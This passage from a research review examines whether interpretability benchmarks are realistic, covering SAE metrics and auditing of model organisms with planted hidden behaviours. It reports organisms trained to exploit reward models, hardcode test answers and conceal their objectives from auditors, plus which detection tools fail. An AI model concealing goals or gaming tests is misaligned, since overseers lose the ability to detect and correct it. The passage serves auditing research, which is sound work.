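Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic partly because it reproduces findings from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. But the audit then uses SynthSAEBench to judge the metrics in SAEBench. If we trust SynthSAEBench because it agrees with SAEBench, it is harder to count its disagreement with part of SAEBench as evidence against that part.

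On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka best on five of eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. Two of those five were SCR and TPP, which the audit recommends abandoning. The other three were sparse probing, a test of whether editing one fact about an entity leaves other facts unchanged, and a test of whether specific features leave gaps in general ones. These three results still give SynthSAEBench some support, but less than all five did.

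The argument still has some value despite its circularity, because SynthSAEBench also reproduces findings that don't depend on SCR or TPP, such as the finding that classifiers trained with the correct answers outperform SAEs. However, matching a handful of broad patterns doesn't establish that the generator has the right crosstalk or proportion of rare features, because several different generators might reproduce the same patterns.

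The audit's best evidence therefore comes from real models. Chanin ran the metrics five times on one SAE for Gemma, changing only the random seed, so any change in the scores was noise. The standard deviation was 39 per cent of the average score for TPP with 10 directions, 4.4 per cent for SCR, and about 0.2 per cent for an expanded version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. This is strong evidence against using a single run of TPP to choose between similar SAEs, and it requires no assumption about the model's features.

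Chanin also tracked four SAEs as they trained on Gemma's activations. When he removed 500 directions, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, and SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even when he removed the usual 10. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are faulty, since training should improve an SAE. He is probably right, but training directly improves only reconstruction and sparsity, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. A defender of SCR could therefore argue that the features did get worse. This evidence doesn't depend on SynthSAEBench, but it is less conclusive than the noise measurements.

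Another check on Gemma complicates Chanin's recommendations. He shuffled a trained SAE's directions, so that each SAE activation went with the wrong direction. The shuffled SAE is useless for reconstructing or editing the model's activations.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
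| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 directions | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 directions | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Automated interpretability and the two forms of sparse probing did not detect the damage. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what activates each direction and then predicts new activations from that description. These three metrics use only the SAE's activations, so they cannot show whether its directions are correct. SCR and TPP did detect the damage, although Chanin advises against using them. Someone who needs an SAE only to detect concepts can reasonably rely on sparse probing, but someone who plans to edit a model with the SAE's directions also needs another test.

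### If features are not directions

Both 2026 generators, like Conjecture's, build every sample by adding up fixed directions. SAEs assume that data has this structure, so the tests favour them in that respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that because SAEs have trouble even when this assumption is true, the bottleneck is in the architectures and the training. They are responding to people who attribute SAEs' poor performance on language models to the assumption being wrong.

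The synthetic results show that SAEs need better architectures or training even if language models represent features as directions. But they can't show that language models do so, and SAEs may be both poorly trained or designed and based on a wrong assumption about features. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE could reconstruct the circle well using seven directions, but a list of those directions would omit the order of the days. None of these benchmarks includes a planted circle, so none would penalise that omission.

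Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may not be linear and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in a synthetic model. They hope to add more complicated shapes, but expect scoring an SAE on them to be difficult. They also suggest building synthetic models on rival assumptions, training SAEs on each, and checking which SAEs behave most like those trained on language models. If only the SAEs trained on data with circles did, for example, this would be evidence that the language models contain something similar.

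## Whether planted behaviours are easier to find than learned ones

The argument about how to generate realistic features doesn't apply to model organisms, but the training that implants their behaviour is still artificial. A deployed model picks up its behaviours from huge and varied training data, often without anyone intending it, whereas a model organism usually gets its behaviour from a short period of extra training on a single subject. If that extra training leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, a tool can score well just by detecting them.

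### How researchers implant a behaviour

Most organisms begin as a finished chat model. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a small amount of new data. To make a model that favours Italian food, they could use any of three kinds of data:

- Demonstrations are conversations in which an assistant behaves as intended, for example by suggesting risotto to someone who wants ideas for dinner. The model learns to imitate the assistant's replies.
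- Synthetic documents are invented articles, advertisements or reports that describe the behaviour or take it for granted. The model learns to predict their text, and the behaviour carries over into its conversations.
- Preference pairs are two replies to the same request, one with the risotto and one without. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the reply with the risotto more likely relative to the other.

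For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama on either demonstrations or synthetic documents. For each behaviour, the demonstrations were 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The synthetic documents were 40,000 texts about fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4, which Llama learned to play. The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. One method trained the models to imitate evasive replies. The other, KTO, also penalised replies that confessed, and it produced models that concealed their behaviours better.

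### The tools

Several tools compare an organism with the model it was made from. The researcher runs both models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

**δ** = **h**(organism) − **h**(original)

Averaging **δ** over thousands of unrelated texts removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what the fine-tuning changed everywhere. The logit lens can then translate the average into words. Alternatively, the researcher can steer the organism by adding a multiple of the average back in as it writes:

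**h**(steered) = **h**(organism) + α**δ**

A larger α exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added, until the text stops making sense.

The logit lens has a weakness in early layers, because it treats their activations as if they were already in the format of the last layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. It estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would alter the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averages the estimate over 1,000 prompts:

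J = average of ∂**h**(final layer) / ∂**h**(this layer)

word probabilities = softmax( W · norm( J**h** ) )

W is the model's matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J left the activations unchanged, the result would be the ordinary logit lens.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle receives a prompt containing placeholder words, with the other model's activations added at those positions, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Its training set had about a million examples, consisting of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.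 None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle has to generalise to find an implanted secret.

### Early successes

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model organism that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders used in training. They had also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective without being told what it was. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the tools that helped.

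This was a good test in that the teams had to come up with the right hypothesis themselves. But it used only one organism, and nobody can repeat the game with people who know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. Gurnee and colleagues also got a promising result with the Jacobian lens when they found the words "reward" and "bias" in the activations of a model trained to please biased reward models.

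Activation oracles outperformed earlier white-box methods on two sets of model organisms that keep secrets. In the first set, 20 models played a game in which they hinted at a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method. In the second set, the models followed coded instructions and hid that they were doing so. The oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent.

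*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such scores are hard to interpret, since an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. This is less of a worry when the text doesn't contain the secret, but the activations could still contain an unusually strong trace of the secret because of how the researchers implanted it.

### Traces on unrelated text

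*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how this suspicion arose. Slocum was implanting false facts in models to build test cases for auditors, and noticed that the facts appeared in the models' outputs even when they were barely relevant. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found the false facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them, so the test cases were too easy.

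In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models. They averaged activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the implanted behaviours, then translated the differences into words with the logit lens and a related tool, Patchscope. With Patchscope, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. For a model trained to love cats using only lists of numbers, the differences produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

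The researchers gave this material to an AI agent and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject.

| Agent | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, five questions | 91% | 30% |
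| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent that hadn't asked the models anything did about twice as well as the one that had questioned them 50 times.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they took the organism's activations and replaced only the part lying along **δ** with the corresponding part from the original model:

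**h**(edited) = **h**(organism) + P( **h**(original) − **h**(organism) )

Here P keeps only the component in the direction of **δ**. The edit made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect on it.

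The obvious way to weaken the trace is to mix ordinary texts into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened it considerably, and with 40,000 ordinary texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, the added texts also left the false facts less firmly implanted in the models. This effect was large for one small Llama model, so some of the drop in detection may have come from the behaviour being weaker rather than better hidden.

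Minder and colleagues also looked at broader training. Turning a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, and specialising a model in a whole professional domain left a partial one. This is the most direct evidence in the study that implants are easier to find than what models learn in ordinary training. But nobody checked whether the tools could find a particular habit that a chat model had picked up during ordinary training, which would be a better comparison.

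Cloud and Slocum themselves give two reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. Companies sometimes deploy models that customers have fine-tuned on narrow data, and the organisms are realistic stand-ins for those models. A model that was scheming against its developers might also represent scheming in unrelated conversations, much as the cake model represents cakes. The second reason is a guess about future models, though, and I wouldn't rely on a tool that worked only if the guess was right.

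### When an agent has to use the tool

AuditBench, published in February 2026, partly addresses these worries by varying how its organisms learned their behaviours. The investigator agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tools were all black-box methods in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Success rose to 58 per cent with one that had the organism continue raw text outside the chat format, and to 53 per cent with another that had it write the user's side of the conversation.

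White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest organisms, which were trained on documents and then taught to imitate evasive replies. On organisms trained with KTO, access to a white-box tool lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on demonstrations.

The organisms trained on demonstrations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse on them than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who built only the easiest kind of organism would have concluded that white-box tools help auditors.

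The black-box results also depend on the implant. Text completion found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on organisms trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits the training format, since a model that has learned to predict reports about PRISM-4's flaws may well write another. A deployed model that had learned from people's ratings to flatter them would probably have no such reports to reproduce. Another organism gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue in nearly every run.

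AuditBench also exposed what Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To develop their tools cheaply, they first checked whether a tool's output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Often it did, but the agent still failed. They identify three causes:

- Agents neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, the agent never used it.
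- Noisy tools distracted agents. Steering a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and agents investigated those instead. Success with this tool fell to 22.3 per cent.
- Agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One organism cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

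An SAE helped in at least one case. On a model organism that was quietly sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

The gap between tool and agent is partly due to the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. A stronger investigator would probably neglect fewer tools and chase fewer false leads. But the gap is still relevant to early studies, which often scored a tool by asking someone who already knew the answer whether the output was relevant. That person can recognise "competitive programming" as a clue much more easily than an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

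### Three behaviours and seven recipes

AuditBench can't fully explain why some of its organisms were easier to audit. The models trained on documents also confessed more readily, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that the benchmark did not equalise how strongly its models showed a behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) was designed to remove this confound by implanting the same behaviour in many ways, at nearly the same strength, and comparing how well the tools worked on each resulting model.

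The three behaviours were harmless. One kind of organism treated eight false claims about baking cakes as true, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Another was biased towards Italian food, and the third mentioned submarines whenever a conversation involved military matters.

In six of the seven recipes, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed half and half with ordinary data. For the seventh, integrated training, they reran the original DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, which they could do because its training data is public. They altered or added less than 2.5 per cent of the stage's roughly 378,000 preference pairs, so the model learned to favour Italian food while learning everything else the stage teaches. By contrast, the shortest recipe for Italian food on OLMo used 224 documents, all about the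 behaviour.

Seven recipes for three behaviours in two base models, OLMo and Google's Gemma 3 1B, make 42 organisms. Another 19 repeated OLMo recipes with the data in a different order or generated in a different way, for a total of 61. (Gemma's own training data isn't public, so its integrated version went through an added copy of OLMo's DPO stage.)

The researchers also trained 96 students by distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies. For example, an Italian-food teacher based on Gemma answered questions about food, and a clean OLMo model learned to imitate the answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because related models can pass on traits through hidden signals in their text.

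To match the strength of a behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues measured its expression rate:

expression rate = replies that show the behaviour ÷ replies to prompts that should trigger it

They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the recipes for each behaviour produced it at similar rates. On 435 new prompts, 75 to 81 per cent of replies from the main OLMo organisms mentioned submarines (21 per cent for the unmodified model), 23 to 31 per cent stated the false cake facts (3 per cent), and 9 to 15 per cent promoted Italian food (3 per cent). On unrelated prompts, none of the organisms in the main comparison showed its behaviour more than 1 per cent of the time.

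The researchers also gave ordinary replies from the models to an AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour. The investigator could sometimes guess the behaviour of the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left all the document-trained submarine models out of the main results. For most of the remaining organisms, it could learn almost nothing about the behaviour from the replies alone.

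### How much the recipe mattered

The researchers then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. For the oracles and steering, they used prompts unrelated to the behaviours, and a blind investigator had to work out each behaviour from the output. The table shows average accuracy with activation oracles.

| Organisms | Behaviour correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
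| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers from integrated training | 4.8% |

The scoring was fairly generous, since one of the two judges accepted any answer with enough signal about the right topic. But oracles that did reasonably well on typical organisms found little in those from integrated training, and steering also tended to do badly on them. Distillation from a teacher fine-tuned on preference pairs produced organisms that were at least as hard to read, without rerunning a whole training stage. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the student avoids the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning data because it is trained only on the teacher's ordinary replies.

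The logit lens results varied even more. The next table shows how much of the lens's probability fell on relevant words for the OLMo organisms, at the most revealing of the three layers tested.

| Recipe | Submarines | Italian food | Cake facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 3.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 9.5% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 20.8% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
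| Demonstrations, mixed | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 68.7% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| Documents, mixed | excluded | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Documents, unmixed | excluded | 0.04% | 2.4% |

For submarines, the easiest recipe scored 20 times as high as the hardest, although the two organisms mentioned submarines about equally often. Many of the smaller figures are indistinguishable from noise, so the exact ranking of recipes in the other two columns is unreliable. But the recipe that was easiest to read for submarines was almost unreadable for Italian food. A benchmark with only one recipe could have made the logit lens look excellent or useless, depending on the behaviour its designer chose.

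The ranking of the recipes also changed between base models. Under oracles and steering, the recipes ranked in much the same order on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but in quite different orders for the cake facts. Organisms trained on submarine data that the researchers regenerated from scratch were generally harder to read than the old ones at a similar expression rate. Randomness in training doesn't seem to explain these differences, because shuffling the order of the data changed the scores very little. But the researchers tried this only on the cake organisms, which were already hard to read.

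Mixing in ordinary data lowered accuracy much less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This may be partly because the researchers matched the expression rate. To make the mixed cake organism's behaviour as strong as the unmixed one's, they trained it on about 6,750 preference pairs about cakes, compared with about 2,700 for the unmixed one. The extra training may have restored some of the trace that the ordinary data would have diluted. Minder and colleagues had kept the amount of behaviour data fixed, so the behaviour could weaken.

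Most of the good scores also required comparison with the original model. Without it, the 68.7 per cent score for submarines fell to about 0.001 per cent. An auditor may have an earlier checkpoint of a deployed model, but there is often no version that differs from the deployed model only in the suspicious behaviour. SAEs did poorly even with the original model for comparison. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve Gemma organisms scored above the estimated noise, and only slightly.

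The study's models have about a billion parameters, too few for sophisticated deception, and liking Italian food is a poor stand-in for a secret loyalty. A larger model might represent a complicated goal more distinctly, which could make it easier to find, or spread it over more of its internals. The models also expressed the Italian food preference at low rates, so some of the tools may have failed because the behaviour was weak. These limits don't undermine the main comparison, which was between organisms with the same behaviour at nearly the same strength, but they make the 41 and 11 per cent poor estimates of how often an oracle would succeed on a frontier model.

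### Whether integrated training is natural

Szablewski and colleagues call integrated training more realistic, and in some ways it is, because the model learns the behaviour alongside many other things, as a deployed model would. But an AI model wrote or rewrote the examples, and the researchers chose how many to include and put them all into one late stage of training. Many of the behaviours that worry people could come from somewhere else, such as reinforcement learning that accidentally rewards cheating. The researchers expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

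Being hard to read is not itself evidence that a model organism is realistic, so we can't identify the most natural training recipe by choosing the one on which tools do worst. Someone could make an organism hard to read in an unnatural way, for instance by training it to produce misleading logit lens outputs. Distilled students are about as hard to read as organisms from integrated training, yet few deployed models acquired their unwanted behaviours from a teacher in which those behaviours had been planted.

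Studies also need to check whether planting a behaviour changes a model's activations in the same way as learning it naturally. Checking that an organism still resembles the model it came from can't establish this, because natural learning changes activations too. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring whether an organism keeps its general abilities, and they list the naturalness of its activations among the things a study can report. These checks would catch a badly damaged organism. Wang and colleagues' table of earlier work lists *The Model Organism Lottery* as measuring only how often the target behaviour occurs.

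A better test would start from a behaviour that nobody planted. OLMo's public data and checkpoints make this feasible. Suppose its DPO stage had taught it to flatter users. Researchers could find the preference pairs responsible, remove them, and rerun the stage to get a baseline model that doesn't flatter. They could then implant flattery with each recipe, match its strength to the original's, and run every tool on the original model and the implanted ones, always using the baseline for comparison. The integrated version would need newly written preference pairs, because restoring the removed ones would just recreate the original model.

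If the tools scored about the same on the natural flatterer and the integrated version, but much higher on the models fine-tuned afterwards, that would be good evidence for integrated training. If the natural flatterer was as easy to read as the fine-tuned models, the worry about narrow fine-tuning would look exaggerated, at least for flattery. Testing one habit wouldn't be enough, since the training recipes ranked so differently for cakes, Italian food and submarines. A habit learned through reinforcement learning would need a separate comparison.

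## What it shows when a method fails a planted test

The lower-bound argument justifies rejecting a method that fails on a planted case, provided the case is easier than the target in every respect that matters to the method. Fine-tuning leaves traces in activations, which suggests that planted behaviours are usually easier to find. But fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a method may fail because of that damage. Two studies from 2026, which used some of the same models, make it possible to check whether damage explains a failure.

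### A hidden rule and ten examples

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained a hidden decision rule into each of 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields. Five have two values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. Each rule is a decision tree of depth one to four, and its depth equals the number of fields it tests. At depth one, a rule might be "yes if the car is used". The researchers kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95 per cent of validation cases.

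An agent then predicts a model's decisions. It sees the model's answers to ten random inputs and, in most versions of the test, one tool's output for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 turns these into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers that the agent predicts correctly.

A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest to add a false one, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real rule. Zhong and colleagues varied this because an auditor with a white-box tool may succeed only because of what the model says about itself. They call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

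gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here, I is the information that the tool's output W gives about the model's answer Y beyond what the examples D, the explanation V and the new input X provide. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero even for a perfect tool.

Two of the tools use gradients. The simpler one measures how strongly a small change to each field would shift the model's preference between yes and no, and relevance patching (RelP) modifies that calculation. The other white-box tools are the logit lens; a similar method that compares activations with the model's representations of single words; SAE features with written descriptions; and circuit tracing, which draws a graph of features leading from the input to the answer. A black-box alternative begins the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue.

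The table shows how many percentage points each addition gained or lost relative to an agent that had only the ten examples.

| Added to the ten examples | No reasons taught | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| RelP | +4.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| Simple gradient | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| SAE features | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Logit lens | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
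| Word similarity | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Circuit tracing | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| The model's own reason | +1.4 | +8.8 | −1.9 |

The model's own reason was the most useful addition when it was true, but it misled the agent when false. Only the gradient tools helped in every condition. They improved the agent's naming of the right fields more than its accuracy, because an agent that knows the fields still has to guess the thresholds. On models that had learned no reasons, RelP raised the agent's F1 for fields from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent.

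It is possible to beat the baseline without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and predicts by a vote of the rest. It gained 2.1 to 3.5 points, and on models with false reasons it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program has an unfair advantage because it is built for rules that are trees, but a few points of accuracy are still weak evidence that a tool has extracted something from a model's internals. RelP's lead over the program in naming fields, 78.4 to 68.0 per cent, is better evidence.

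### The case for taking the failures seriously

Zhong and colleagues argue explicitly that their test is a lower bound on the difficulty of real auditing. Because the rules are short and the input names every field that could matter, they say methods that struggle here are "unlikely to solve the harder real-world auditing problem".

They also checked whether the agent caused the failures. For each field in the car models, they tested whether a tool scored the field higher when the rule used it than when it didn't. RelP did so about 90 per cent of the time and the simple gradient about 85 per cent. SAE features did so 50 or 51 per cent of the time and a version of the logit lens that scores field names 50 per cent, which is roughly chance.

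The SAE output for a model that says yes to used cars suggests why. It included features for an item's condition, but also for BMWs and vehicle safety, which had nothing to do with the rule. Such features respond to what the text mentions, whether or not the model uses it to decide. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the auditing agent. It improved on RelP by only one or two points, and its attempts to use SAE features and the logit lens made the results worse.

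Gradients found the information, so it was in the models, but making better use of the other tools' output did not recover it. It is still uncertain whether training the rule into the models damaged something those tools need.

### Measuring the damage

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that researchers validate a model organism before testing anything on it. The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise. The organism should also resemble the model it came from in four respects:

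- General knowledge, measured with the MMLU exam.
- Chat quality, measured with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to 80 questions.
- Natural reasoning. A judge sees worked maths solutions from both models and tries to tell which model wrote a new one.
- Natural activations. Patchscope turns the average activation difference on unrelated text into words, and a judge counts those that relate to the planted behaviour.

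All four scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurable difference from the original. For reasoning, the score is

naturalness = 2 × (1 − judge's accuracy)

with a maximum of 1. A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1.

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to Pando's 80 car models that had learned no reasons. The models kept 85.7 per cent of the original's chat score. They kept 46.7 per cent of its naturalness of reasoning, which means the judge identified the source about 77 per cent of the time. Their activations looked natural, with only 1.4 per cent of the words related to the planted task.

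Zhong and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of car decisions and general text, hoping to preserve the representations that SAEs and circuit tracing depend on, but the tools did no better. The mixture seems to have made the damage worse. In the models Wang and colleagues sampled, one for each depth, those trained with instruction data kept about 80 per cent of the chat score and those trained with web text about 63 per cent. The judge recognised the reasoning of both kinds at least 96 per cent of the time. This result therefore doesn't rule out damage as a cause of the tools' failure.

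### Retraining the same rules

Wang and colleagues then planted the same 80 rules again, starting from the original Gemma and training on preference pairs (DPO). The new models followed their rules at least 95 per cent of the time, as the old ones had. They kept about 94 per cent of the chat score and 88 per cent of the naturalness of reasoning.

For each tool, the researchers ran Pando's test five times on every old and new model, and asked whether the models that had recovered most were also those on which the tool had improved most:

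change in accuracy = constant for the tree's depth + β₁(change in MMLU) + β₂(change in chat) + β₃(change in reasoning) + β₄(change in activations)

For the logit lens, β₁ and β₂ were both 0.34, so a model whose MMLU score improved by one standard deviation more than average tended to gain about a third of a standard deviation more in accuracy. The four changes together explained 25 per cent of the variance beyond tree depth (p = 0.0002). For the agent with only ten examples, they explained 1 per cent, as expected, because the damage could not affect anything that agent uses.

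One model, for example, followed a rule that usually rejected BMWs and accepted Toyotas. Across six cases where the model rejected a BMW, the lens placed the word "BMW" among the ten most likely words 13 times in the old version and 64 times in the retrained version. With the old readings, the agent found a rule based only on price in four of five runs, with 56 per cent accuracy. With the new readings, it found a rule that included the brand in four of five runs, with 74 to 77 per cent accuracy.

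The result for circuit tracing was weaker. It explained 16 per cent of the variance, and leaving out a single model could make it statistically insignificant. SAE features showed no reliable relation. For RelP, the chat coefficient was −0.31, but the overall result was not significant after correction for the number of tools tested.

These are correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Preference training may store a rule in a different form as well as doing less damage. The regression shows only that the logit lens gained more where the model had recovered more, not that the lens now beats the ten-example baseline.

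The researchers found a confounder in their own data that shows how easily such correlations arise. Among the old models, better chat and MMLU scores went with higher accuracy for nearly every tool, but also for the agent with only ten examples, which cannot benefit from a more capable model. The cause was that some rules were simpler than others. Pando assigns the answers at the ends of each tree partly at random, so a tree may test a field that doesn't affect the answer. Half of the depth-two rules in this group could be reproduced with a single field. Simple rules are easy to guess and damage a model less when it learns them. Once the researchers controlled for rule simplicity, the correlations disappeared.

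They argue that comparing each model with its retrained version avoids the problem, because both have the same rule. The comparison removes any constant effect of the rule's complexity, but a simple rule also leaves less damage to repair and less accuracy to gain, so complexity could still make the two changes correlate. The regression should include complexity, as it does depth.

### The same models, read in two ways

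Wang and colleagues also reran two of the tools, the logit lens and activation oracles, on 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, which vary the training recipe while keeping each behaviour's strength about the same. When they applied the logit lens to an organism alone, its score rose with the organism's MMLU score (rank correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). Its score had no clear relation to these measures when they applied it to the difference between the organism and the original model. Activation oracle scores had no clear relation to them in either case.

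The five submarine organisms show how much this choice matters. One column of the table gives the share of Patchscope's words that relate to the behaviour when it is applied to the difference between the models. The other gives the probability that the logit lens assigns to relevant words when it is applied to the organism alone. The two tools use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

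| Recipe | MMLU, relative to original | Patchscope on the difference | Logit lens on the organism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 100% | 0% | 0.087% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 99.6% | 0% | 0.070% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 99.5% | 0% | 0.069% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 97.8% | 3.1% | 0.016% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 92.1% | 0.2% | 0.016% |

Training on unmixed demonstrations left the clearest trace in the difference between the organism and the original model, yet the logit lens revealed little when applied to that organism alone. Used this way, the lens scored highest on integrated training, which Szablewski and colleagues had found to be among the hardest recipes to read by comparison with the original model.

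The last column needs caution because all its values are tiny. The words counted as relevant include "/sub", which could be part of a file path, and "Buccane", which appeared for all five organisms. If the unmodified OLMo also gives such words a little probability, organisms closer to it will score higher without revealing anything about submarines. The correlation also largely reflects the difference between DPO and supervised training, since organisms trained with DPO nearly always scored higher on both capability and the lens.

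### Three medical biases

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained biases into Llama 3.1 8B. One kind of model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favoured low doses for Asian patients. They used several training recipes, and 163 of the resulting models showed their bias reliably enough to use. An AI auditor investigated each model with and without white-box tools, and a judge scored the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5.

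The next table gives the rank correlation between a model's capabilities and the share of words from the Jacobian lens that were relevant to its bias.

| Bias | Models | MMLU | Chat quality | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | 59 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age | 43 | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

These numbers are all positive for race but all negative for age. If damage generally made behaviours harder to read, they would be positive for both. Wang and colleagues conclude that validation scores predict what a tool will reveal, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the relationship. These models were also much less damaged than Pando's, so the amount of damage varied little between them.

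How often a model mentioned its bias mattered more, and correlated at 0.79 with how well the auditor did with chat alone. Models with the race bias mentioned it in 79 per cent of the reasoning that led to a biased answer, compared with 44 per cent for gender and 9 per cent for age. This is the same elicitation confounder, in models whose developers had not trained them to give reasons.

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO and then a partial return to the original model by averaging the weights:

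merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × organism

For one model with the age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while medical accuracy and natural reasoning moved closer to the original model's. At 0.6 the bias became too weak to use. Merging gave the best average validation score for all three biases, but it beat ordinary DPO by only about 0.003 to 0.012. Merging may do little about readable traces, because scaling down the change in weights should shrink the activation difference without much changing its direction, which is what a tool such as Patchscope reads.

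The researchers also advise against mixing in chat data, which Minder and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for those traces. In all six comparisons on the medical models, adding chat data made the reasoning less natural, partly by introducing its bullet points and formatting.

### Too easy and too hard

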